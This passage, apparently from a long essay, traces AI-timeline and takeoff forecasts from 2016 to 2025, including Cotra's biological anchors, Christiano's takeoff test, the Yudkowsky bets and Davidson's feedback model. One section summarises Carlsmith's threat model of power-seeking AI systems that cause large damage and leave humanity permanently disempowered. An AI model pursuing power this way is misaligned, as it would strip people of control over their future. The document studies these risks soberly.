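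A rise from 20% to 30% would fit this description, as would one from 40% to 50%. The staff were willing to publish other numerical forecasts. The same post includes predictions of MIRI's progress in five research areas that year, next to scores for the previous two years' predictions. Because of the change in timelines, MIRI put more effort into working with existing AI laboratories, which would have more influence if AGI came soon, and kept some new research private to avoid hastening AGI.

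### A funder's minimum

One risk advocate, Holden Karnofsky, did publish a probability. He had helped found the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker that was about to make AI risk a major priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) gave at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, which Open Philanthropy later stated as by 2036.

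Roughly, transformative AI is AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which any one of these would satisfy:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that leads to such a change
- AI that could do most of the full-time jobs of 2016, or jobs earning more than half of the world's wages, for about what people cost
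- AI-based surveillance, weapons or other technology that is itself the main cause of such a change

AI could meet this definition while lacking many human abilities, so Karnofsky's 10% is a weaker claim than 10% for human-level AI, and much weaker than 10% for a Singularity.

Karnofsky gave little weight to forecasts based on computing power. He also discounted surveys, because he thought most respondents answered off the cuff. He relied mainly on long discussions with three young AI researchers: Dario Amodei (later the chief executive of Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three others, they were listing the "core open problems" of AI, kinds of reasoning that people could do and programs couldn't. It wasn't clear that the list was very long, or that any of the problems would take decades of trial and error to solve. Karnofsky thought that one to three more breakthroughs as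 general as deep learning might be enough.

Recent results gave some support to the idea that a single method could solve many problems. In a yearly image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. Deep learning had also greatly improved speech recognition and learned to play dozens of Atari games. But the group had not published its list of problems, and the three researchers were close friends of Karnofsky's. He acknowledged that readers could not check the most important part of his case.

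Karnofsky published the number because Open Philanthropy's spending partly depended on it. Without it, he wrote, AI would probably still have been one of the funder's causes, but not such a high priority. He had earlier argued against spending money to prevent disasters merely because nobody could prove them extremely unlikely, so he had to show that this case was different. He had looked into the question for a year, and he gave 5% or less to other striking developments over the same period, such as competitive meat grown from stem cells. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would put the probability at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1% or more. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he said Open Philanthropy was placing a larger "bet" on AI that year than on its other focus areas. In 2017 it paid MIRI the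 first $1.25 million of a three-year grant. MIRI spent about $1.9 million that year.

"At least 10%" is a minimum, so his median can't be worked out from it. If the chance were the same every year, exactly 10% in 20 years would mean about 0.5% a year and a median around 2148. On the same assumption, Yudkowsky's and Shulman's 2013 medians both implied clearly more than 10% in 20 years, so Open Philanthropy could decide to fund the work without settling which of them was right.

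### The essay on fire alarms

In October 2017 Yudkowsky published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a reply to people who thought that safety research could wait until AGI was visibly close. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, and 10% of the time when they were with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky argued that people are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicted that there would be no such alarm for AGI before somebody had built it.

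Yudkowsky's historical examples are of experts who were wrong about their own work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. Yudkowsky argued that anyone outside the leading project knows even less. He had told Aaronson in 2008 that not seeing how to do something doesn't mean it is far off.

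He suspected that AI researchers made the same mistake when they judged how far off AGI was by how hard their work was with current tools. At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One was confident that programs, then scoring 50–60% on Winograd schemas (sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve), would not reach 80–90% in that time. A few months later, a breakthrough raised the top score to about 70%. This closed much of the gap with over a year left, though it didn't refute the prediction.

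Yudkowsky also cited a survey of 352 machine learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. One group of respondents gave a 50% chance that all occupations could be fully automated within 121 years. Another group gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. He took the gap as a sign that the respondents were producing numbers without any real estimate behind them. A reader suggested instead that the first group, having just estimated dates for a series of particular occupations, may have felt that "all occupations" had to come later than any of them. Even so, a 77-year difference between the answers to such similar questions is a good reason not to rely on either.

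These are strong arguments against waiting for experts to agree and against trusting anyone who claims to know the decade, but they are much weaker as reasons to give no numbers. If experts are just as likely to say "fifty years" when AGI is two years away as when it is fifty, their saying so shouldn't change a forecaster's estimate. The forecaster can still state that estimate as the years by which AGI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing.

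A comment under the essay illustrates this with a twenty-sided die that someone rolls until it shows a 1. The expected wait is twenty rolls at the start, and it is still twenty rolls just before the 1 comes up. There is never any warning, yet the chance of a 1 is always 5% on the next roll and about 40% within the next ten.

The two examples are also biased, since both men were too pessimistic. Yudkowsky's own forecasts from around 2000 were wrong in the other direction. Flight and fission show that experts can be badly wrong shortly before a breakthrough, but finding out how often that happens would require counting the times they said "fifty years" and were right. Another reader, who thought AGI was further off than Yudkowsky did, pointed out that seeing no sign of a nearly finished AGI is still weak evidence that there isn't one.

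In the essay, Yudkowsky praised wide ranges and asked readers to imagine that everyone gave AGI a 50% chance within N years, but he didn't give a value for N. On whether AlphaGo meant AGI within ten years, he wrote that he didn't know and neither did the reader. He had said much the same about the decade in 2013, but had also given a median then. In its year-end request for donations, MIRI (2017) referred readers to this essay and the April strategy post for its "new views". In those two posts, MIRI said that it expected little warning and now expected AGI sooner, but it didn't give dates.

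### A bet on the end of the world

Nine months before the essay, Yudkowsky had made a bet with a fixed deadline against Caplan, an economist who thought his fears fanciful. Caplan published the terms on a blog (Caplan 2017). He paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth on that date, or if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

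Let p be the probability that Yudkowsky never has to pay, and r the yearly interest rate after inflation at which he discounts future money. The bet lasts almost exactly thirteen years, so he breaks even when

100 = (1 − p) × 200 ÷ (1 + r)^13

| Real discount rate | Value in 2017 of the $200 | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $154.61 | 35% |
| 5% | $106.06 | 6% |

At a real interest rate of just under 5.5%, the break-even probability is zero, because $100 would double by 2030 anyway. Caplan saw this, and described the bet as mainly a prediction that real rates would stay below 5.5%.

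The result is therefore better evidence about interest rates than about AI. If Yudkowsky still held his 2013 median of 2035 and assumed a constant yearly chance, he would put the probability of an intelligence explosion by 2030 at about 34%. At a discount rate of 2%, he would lose slightly on average even if an explosion were certain to kill everyone. At 5%, he would gain on average if an explosion had more than about a 17% chance of killing everyone.

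Even this assumes that Yudkowsky's only alternative was not to borrow. In a comment on the post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan. If a bank would have lent Yudkowsky the $100 at a real rate below 5.5%, the bank loan would have been the better deal whatever he believed, since he wouldn't have had to repay the bank after the end of the world either.

His motive makes the bet an even worse measure of his beliefs. In a comment he explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump's election, while Caplan had won every bet he made. He wanted to "exploit" Caplan's luck by getting him to bet that the world would survive. He was hoping to lose, which would cost him only $100. He stressed that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", but allowed that readers might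 infer something from his choice of 2030, because survival until then had felt like the most he could reasonably request when he jokingly imagined what to ask for.

Two later bets are more informative. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan describes paying Greg Colburn $250 for $500 on the same terms and with the same deadline. With less than four years to run, interest matters much less, and Colburn's break-even probability is above 45% at a 2% interest rate and above 39% at 5%. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet in which nobody pays in advance. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in some year up to 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it, and otherwise loses $1,000. Ignoring the timing of payments, he can expect to gain if he thinks his chance of winning is above one in six. That chance includes a collapse from any cause,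 such as a pandemic.

### A gradual takeoff that could come sooner

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the most influential argument about takeoff in these years, also used world output as its measure. It defined a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Christiano expected a slow takeoff. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the normal rate.

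He argued that a worse version of a technology is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an effect. The world would therefore already be changing very fast before anybody built full AGI. He thought most technologies had followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

The best counterargument Christiano knew was the comparison of humans with chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky had used against Hanson. If the AI just before AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless and the jump to AGI would be sudden. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas companies will make every early AI as useful as they can. He answered the argument from self-improvement similarly, saying that an AI that improves itself slowly will come before one that does it quickly. He also admitted that he didn't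 feel he understood the core of the opposing view.

Christiano's post contains no date for AGI, and its test for a slow takeoff works for any date. Suppose that world output grows by 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% in the years 2031 to 2034 and then doubles in 2035. Output grows 2.6-fold over the first four years, so the takeoff is slow. Suppose instead that output grows by 3% a year until the end of 2039 and then doubles in 2040. Output grows by only 13% in the four years before it doubles, so the takeoff is fast, even though it comes five years later. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how useful AI would be before AGI, and two people who agreed on the date of AGI could still disagree about that.

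The word "slow" has confused readers ever since. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because "slow" mixes up the shape of the curve with its date. Even the shape isn't slow by ordinary standards, as a simple model in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes clear. Suppose that AI can replace people completely, that human output stays at 100, and that AI output triples every year:

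| Year | AI output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. It doubles again in the fifth year. This takeoff is therefore just slow enough to pass Christiano's test, although AI output rises from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would come when AI output rose from 12.5% to 125% of human output. Total output would have grown by only about 12% in the four years before that, so the takeoff would fail the test.

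The post gives no probability for a slow takeoff, but a participant in a later online discussion listed Christiano's probability as 70%. Others objected to the test because an AI that was going to overpower humanity might do so before it much affected economic statistics. In that case the world economy might never double in a year, and the test would have no result.

If Christiano is right, there will be something close to the fire alarm that Yudkowsky thought impossible, because an economy growing by 19% a year would be hard to dispute. But Christiano expected the gap between very powerful AI and incredibly powerful AI to be years rather than decades, so people who waited for that signal would have little time to prepare.

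## 2020 to 2022: language models and the dispute over estimates from computing power

In June 2020 the AI company OpenAI released GPT-3, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It had much the same design as the company's previous model, GPT-2, but was more than a hundred times larger, and it could translate, answer questions and write simple code without special training for any of these tasks. Its abilities raised the question of how much larger a system would have to be to transform the world. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had been working on that question since 2019.

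In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI (TAI). In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described TAI as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. If normal growth is 3% a year, TAI would raise it to about 30%, and the economy would double in under three years. AI could do this without being superintelligent, so her estimates are not dates for an intelligence explosion.

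In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post announcing her report, Cotra asked readers not to share it widely in a "low-bandwidth way", for example by posting its main graphs on Twitter. She thought the report might contain errors, and its conclusions weren't Open Philanthropy's official view. Most people still came to associate it with a single year, 2050.

### From a brain to a date

The hardware arguments of the 1990s were about when a computer would be as fast as a brain. Cotra instead estimated when somebody could afford to train a network roughly the size of a brain, which takes far more computing power than running it. She measured the computation required in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and training GPT-3 took about 10^23 of them.

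Nobody knew how much computing power transformative AI would need, so Cotra took six quantities from biology as "anchors" and weighted each using her own judgement. Three of them differ only in their horizon, which is roughly how long the network works on one example before it receives feedback on its performance. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word and might be months for learning a difficult new skill.

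| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP needed in 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does in a human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, but only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
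| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 9 hours to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animals' nervous systems have ever done | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

Cotra reduced the probability that the smallest amounts of computing power would be enough to train transformative AI, reasoning that if 10^23 FLOP were enough, some company would probably have trained it already. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability.

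The medium-horizon anchor, which she considered the most likely, works like this:

1. A brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Artificial networks are probably less efficient, so TAI needs ten times as many, 10^16.
2. In existing designs, a network that does this much computation has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
3. Extrapolating from smaller networks, one with that many parameters needs about 22 trillion examples.
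4. A typical example lasts 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds.

Multiplying these gives

10^16 × 32,000 × 2.2 × 10^13 ≈ 7 × 10^33 FLOP

Cotra's median is about four times higher, presumably because she combined whole ranges of values and not just the central ones. She estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so the training would have cost about $300,000 trillion, far more than all the wealth in the world.

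Three trends then make the computation affordable. The price of computing halves every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, capped at 1% of the largest economy's output. Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years. The table follows the medium-horizon median, using a halving time of 2.5 years for the algorithms and a US economy that starts at $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year.

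| Year | Largest budget | FLOP it buys | FLOP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^33 |
| 2030 | $6 billion | 9 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^33 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 2 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^32 |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 5 × 10^30 | 1 × 10^32 |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 5 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

The two amounts meet in about 2044. Cotra's model did the same for the full range of every anchor and added up the weights. Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors* (2022), gives the results as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These are the chances that somebody could afford the training, and doing it would take longer. Cotra's rounded conclusion was about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Her more aggressive inputs gave a median of 2040, and her more conservative inputs gave a median of 2090.

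### Karnofsky's and Carlsmith's probabilities

Holden Karnofsky presented the report to a wider audience in a series of blog posts. *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) summarises the report's results as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Elsewhere in the series he gave his own estimates: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He was forecasting AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He suspected Cotra's dates were too late, but preferred to err on the conservative side with such a large claim.

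In 2016 he had already estimated a probability of at least 10% for transformative AI by 2036. Five of those twenty years had since passed without it, so the same minimum now implied a chance of about 0.7% per year, up from 0.5%.

In a separate report in April 2021, another Open Philanthropy researcher, Joseph Carlsmith, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Unlike the numbers above, this is a P(doom). He split the question into six steps, each conditional on the ones before it.

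| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms people at important tasks, makes plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it dangerous but attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
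| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Only the first step is about timelines, and setting it to 100% would raise the product to only 8%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If he was still using the same six steps, shorter timelines alone can't explain the increase. Even with the first two steps at 100%, the other four multiply to just under 10%, so he must have raised his probability for at least one of those four.

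### "The trick that never works"

Yudkowsky replied to Cotra in December 2021 with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a series of mostly imaginary dialogues. In the first, set in 1988, Hans Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010 by estimating when computers will match the brain's computing power. A character with Yudkowsky's later opinions objects that brains and AI systems use resources in different ways. Yudkowsky saw no more reason to expect AGI once engineers could give a computer the brain's computing power than once they could supply it with the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts.

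The objection also applies to his own 1996 calculation of a Singularity in about 2025. Cotra's calculation was more careful, since she included the computing power needed for training and gave ranges, but Yudkowsky thought it had the same basic fault. He argued that at any given time, nobody knows how to build AGI with the methods available, however much computing power they have. By the time the power in Cotra's calculation became affordable, he thought, researchers would have found different methods that needed much less. Cotra allowed for steadily improving algorithms, but he didn't think this covered the problem, because he expected new kinds of method and not just more efficient versions of the old ones.

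He also cited a joke by Charles Platt, the acquaintance who had teased Vinge about thirty years of similar claims, that forecasts always put AI thirty years away. Cotra's estimate of 2050 fits the joke exactly. In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy's representative answers that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have pointed to about 2050. If so, the estimate would not have kept moving later, as forecasts do in Platt's joke. But someone using the method in 2000 would have had to guess how large networks learn, so this test relies on knowledge gained later.

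Yudkowsky believed that Cotra's dates were too late but declined to give a median of his own. He called naming years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions. He conceded that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050, which is consistent with the 2035 he had given in 2013, but also with 2028 or 2042. Alexander mentioned Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan about 2030 as a clue, but Yudkowsky had taken the bet hoping to lose.

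Yudkowsky's reluctance to give a number made the dispute one-sided. Readers could change any of Cotra's inputs and see how her date changed, but they could learn only the direction of Yudkowsky's disagreement. People deciding how to spend money or choose a career still had to use some number, and Cotra's was the one available, though Yudkowsky may have been right that a bad number is worse than none.

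Karnofsky's main defence, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, was that the method is useful even if most of the criticisms are correct. If training a huge network with 2020 methods would probably work, and somebody will probably be able to afford it by the middle of the century, then better methods can only bring TAI forward. On this view, 2050 is a soft upper limit. This answers Yudkowsky's point about new methods well, but it sits awkwardly with Cotra's and Karnofsky's own medians, which were around the middle of the century. Anyone who thinks 2050 is roughly the latest reasonable date should have an earlier median.

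### How much depended on the inputs

The same model produced very different dates depending on who used it. One person who changed the spreadsheet's inputs to match their own views got a median of about 2030. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn reweighted the anchors, made other changes and concluded that TAI was most likely between 2025 and 2040. But *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which uses predictions that experienced forecasters made in a 2022 tournament, gives a median of about 2090. Compared with Cotra, those forecasters expected computing prices to fall more slowly, budgets to grow less and algorithms to improve less.

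A critic later asked why people didn't admit that their intuition came before their inputs. The person who had arrived at 2030 replied that trying out different inputs had instead changed their intuition. Both can happen. As the spread from 2030 to 2090 shows, people who disagreed about the inputs couldn't use the model to settle the date, but they could use it to see which measurements would help.

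Several of those measurements now exist. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander concluded that Cotra had been close on spending and computing prices but had greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. She had assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while the later estimate was 3 times. Changing only this figure in the medium-horizon example, from 2020 onwards, moves the date from 2044 to 2032.

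Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had researched least. Her main source measured how quickly the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition result had fallen. She assumed slower progress for TAI, because it would have to do many different things well. Alexander thought she had erred partly because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for that old task, while the hardest tasks still offered many.

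He also thought Yudkowsky had been right that the dates were too late, but wrong about the reason. As of February 2026, the new kind of method Yudkowsky predicted hadn't appeared, and the existing one had improved faster than Cotra expected. A reader quoted in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argued that an estimate with so many caveats should have stayed private. But because Cotra published every input, other people could find the one that caused most of the error.

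### Kokotajlo's case for about 2030

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, accepted much of Cotra's framework but reached a date about twenty years earlier. In a 2021 post, he asked what people could build with the ideas of 2020 and about 10^35 FLOP, a trillion times the computing power of the largest projects of the time. His possibilities included an enormous language model, a game-playing program trained on a huge range of games, and a simulation of evolution. He thought it very likely that at least one would be transformative.

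Cotra's weights imply only about a 50% chance that TAI needs less than 10^35 FLOP. Someone who raises that chance to 80% or 90% must also give more probability to much smaller amounts, unless they think TAI needs almost exactly 10^35 FLOP. Those smaller amounts would be affordable in the 2020s and early 2030s. Karnofsky cited the post as a reason to suspect that Cotra had overestimated the computing power required.

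Nobody can run these experiments, which weakens the argument. Readers have to judge by intuition whether a program a trillion times beyond anything familiar would be transformative. Cotra's calculation was meant to constrain this kind of intuition, though her long-horizon and evolution anchors also depend on intuition.

Kokotajlo also thought 2050 was the wrong date to plan for, even if transformative AI did arrive then. He was more concerned with the point of no return, when people who want to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so, which could come well before the economy speeds up. His median for AGI in these years was around 2030. A listener remembers a 2022 talk in which he argued for ten-year timelines and credited Cotra's work.

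"What 2026 Looks Like", his best-known piece from this period, gives almost no probabilities. He posted it on Less Wrong in August 2021 as a year-by-year story of AI from 2022, in which companies spend over $100 million on a single training run, chatbots become popular, governments and parties use AI for propaganda, and programmers link many copies of a language model together to do work that one copy can't.

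He explained that most discussion of the future dealt with abstractions such as growth rates, and that writing a concrete story forces an author to notice which events are plausible. He tried to base each year's events on the year before rather than on an ending he already had in mind. He had wanted to continue to the Singularity but stopped at 2026, before anyone in the story builds AGI, so it is easy to mistake the title for a forecast that AGI would arrive that year. He used the method again in *AI 2027*.

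### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano discussed Christiano's 2018 argument for a gradual takeoff at length in writing. They had trouble finding something to bet on, because both expected the next few years to look fairly ordinary. Yudkowsky also thought the trends that mattered most would be hard to identify in advance.

They eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six very difficult problems. Christiano published the terms in February 2022. The question was whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal at the Olympiad of 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, within the usual two sessions of four and a half hours. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. An existing AI challenge also required developers to release the program publicly beforehand, but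 Yudkowsky left out that condition because it had nothing to do with ability. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

They bet their reputations but no money. Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the first five of the six problems in the last contest the bet covered. Each system scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The contest's graders marked DeepMind's answers.

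If the two limits are treated as exact probabilities, an AI gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's. Someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, or 67% to 33%. Had no AI won gold, that person should have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or 52% to 48%. Yudkowsky therefore stood to gain more credibility from the bet than he could lose, although he too may have thought a gold medal unlikely.

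The 2025 result is better evidence that Christiano expected mathematical AI too late than that he was wrong to expect a gradual takeoff. The bet tested when AI would reach one level in one subject, and somebody who expected a gradual takeoff in the 2020s would have given a high probability to gold by 2025. DeepMind's systems had also scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold, though they took up to three days over some problems. Going from 28 points to 35 in a year is rapid improvement, but it isn't a sudden jump from uselessness.

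### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on Less Wrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of making powerful AI safe, or even try very hard. He argued that since survival was out of reach, people should aim to die with a little more dignity, by which he meant doing things that would have improved the odds of survival.

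He defined dignity as the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds adds one unit. Improving the odds from 1:1,000 to 1:500 therefore counts as much as improving them from 1:1 to 2:1, although the first raises the probability of survival by only 0.1 percentage points and the second by 17. The definition gave people who had lost hope a reason to keep working. He also used it to argue against desperate or unethical schemes, which he thought would mostly make things worse.

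The date made some readers wonder whether he was serious. In a Q&A at the end, he said of course it was a joke, then called it a preview of what he might need to say later, and left readers to decide what to believe. He was plainly far more pessimistic than most of the field, but the post doesn't give a percentage.

It also gives no year for AGI, so it can't be counted as a forecast that the Singularity was closer. His pessimism came mainly from his view that safety research was making too little progress and that AI companies would not stop. Those could be reasons to consider doom nearly certain whether AGI came in 2027 or 2047. A later date would help only if people used the extra time well, and he had come to doubt that they would.

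### Cotra moves her median to 2040

In August 2022 Cotra published new estimates in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, which were her overall beliefs and didn't come straight from the model.

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | about 8% in the model | about 15% |
| By 2036 | about 15% | about 35% |
| Median | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| By 2050 | about 50% | about 60% |

She listed seven reasons for expecting TAI sooner, roughly from most to least important:

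- **A lower bar.** She had imagined AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research. If that made progress ten times faster, ten more years of work on an AI scientist would take one.
- **Less need to learn new skills quickly.** An AI that speeds up AI research might only need to write code and run experiments much like those it had seen in training. This made the short-horizon anchor more plausible.
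- **A language-model anchor.** She gave explicit weight to the possibility that a brain-sized successor to GPT-3, with a horizon of about one second, would be enough. Her short-horizon anchor had a median of 32 seconds.
- **Feedback from money and AI.** Useful products would attract more investment in chips and algorithms, and early AI systems could do some of the research. Her 2020 model had simply extended past trends.
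- **No sign of a wall.** Larger networks had continued to improve. She had expected this, so it changed her view only modestly.
- **Some surprisingly fast results.** On several tests, AI had improved faster than forecasters predicted.
- **A correction.** A dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed.

The correction alone moves the date in the medium-horizon example from 2044 to about 2041. Counting a less capable AI as transformative matters more, but it also makes the two medians hard to compare, because part of the ten-year change came from this looser definition and not from expecting any particular ability sooner.

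Two developments suggested a later date for TAI. Companies had found fewer valuable uses for language models than Cotra expected, and DeepMind's new Chinchilla research suggested that a network of a given size needs more training data than she had assumed. Some readers thought she had misread Chinchilla. They argued that it showed how to get better results for the same money, so it should make AI come sooner. Her reading follows if TAI has to be about the size of a brain, but they doubted that assumption. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, she had also become a little less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025.

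The new percentages didn't fit together very well. Cotra had mentioned a 10% chance by about 2026, which left only 5% for the next four years and 20% for the six after that. When a reader pointed this out, she agreed that 10% by 2026 looked a bit high and was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028. She was more willing to defend the drop in yearly probability after 2040, from nearly 4% to 1%. She argued that by then companies would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and couldn't keep increasing their budgets so quickly.

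She acknowledged pressures on her judgement in both directions. Changing her mind too much would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable, which gave her a motive to move slowly. But most of her friends believed in short timelines, and for two years she had constantly heard that hers were too long and almost never that they were too short. Other people were also influenced by their peers. *Updating my AI timelines* gives, as one reason for moving to earlier dates, that almost everyone else had done so, even after allowing for a bandwagon effect. When forecasters influence one another in this way, ten of them moving their medians is much weaker evidence than if each had done so independently.

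Many readers learned of the update from a headline, Stein-Perlman's *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (2022). A commenter asked that the title include the word "median" and the 15% chance by 2030, so that nobody would conclude they were safe until 2040.

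## 2023 to autumn 2025: forecasts of automated AI research

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, most published timelines gave a date for human-level or transformative AI. Over the next two years, several well-known forecasters shifted to predicting the earlier point when AI would take over the work of improving AI. Cotra had started to do this in 2022, when she decided that automating most AI research would be enough to count as transformative.

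In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023), Carl Shulman argued that an intelligence explosion can begin once AI adds about as much to research as the human researchers do. If better software doubles effective computing power every eight months, and AI then doubles the researchers' output, the next doubling takes four months and produces AI that helps even more. Such an AI could still have serious weaknesses, because a company can run thousands of cheap copies on small problems and have them vote on the answers. Shulman thought human-level AI would arrive "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion", because by the time AI equals people in every respect, the tens of millions of advanced chips that factories make each year could do the work of hundreds of millions of researchers.

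Shulman also had the kind of figures Hanson had asked for in 1998. While the amount of computation a dollar could buy grew a millionfold, the workforce behind the improvement grew 18-fold. That is about twenty doublings of computation, so each doubling needed roughly 16% more researchers than the one before. Hanson's objection would have ruled out Yudkowsky's shrinking doubling times only if each doubling needed at least twice as many. At 16%, Yudkowsky's 1996 series still reaches infinity, after 43 months instead of 36. Shulman accepted that chips would eventually approach physical limits, and that anything else the work depended on could delay it.

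### Davidson's feedback loop

Tom Davidson built a full model of this process in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. He measured progress in "effective compute":

effective compute = quality of software × computation per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

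His best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he found anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. He then estimated how quickly the world would cover that distance:

- In a rough calculation without any help from AI, effective compute grows about threefold a year, and takeoff lasts 8 years.
- A more careful treatment of human investment lengthens this to 12 years.
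- When partly automated research speeds up both chips and software, takeoff shortens to 5 years.
- Across many combinations of plausible inputs, the median is about 3 years.

Davidson's own median was also 3 years, but he gave a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years. He expected superintelligence within a year of full automation. Scott Alexander reviewed the report in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* and compared this sort of "slow" takeoff to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

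Using Cotra's assumptions about how much computation AGI needs, Davidson's model gave a median date of 2043, ten years earlier than hers. The difference came from AI's help with research, larger training budgets and the possibility of running huge numbers of copies of an AI.

By 2025 Davidson was working on a narrower question: what happens if AI automates AI research but the number of chips stays fixed? The answer depends on how many times the software's efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Call this number R. Each new doubling needs 2^(1/R) times as much research as the last, but the AI researchers have become twice as productive in the meantime. Each doubling therefore takes

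2^(1/R) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/R − 1)

times as long as the one before. If R is above 1, progress speeds up. If R is below 1, it fades.

Suppose software used to double once a year and automation makes research ten times faster, so the first doubling takes 1.2 months. The table shows one case on each side of the threshold.

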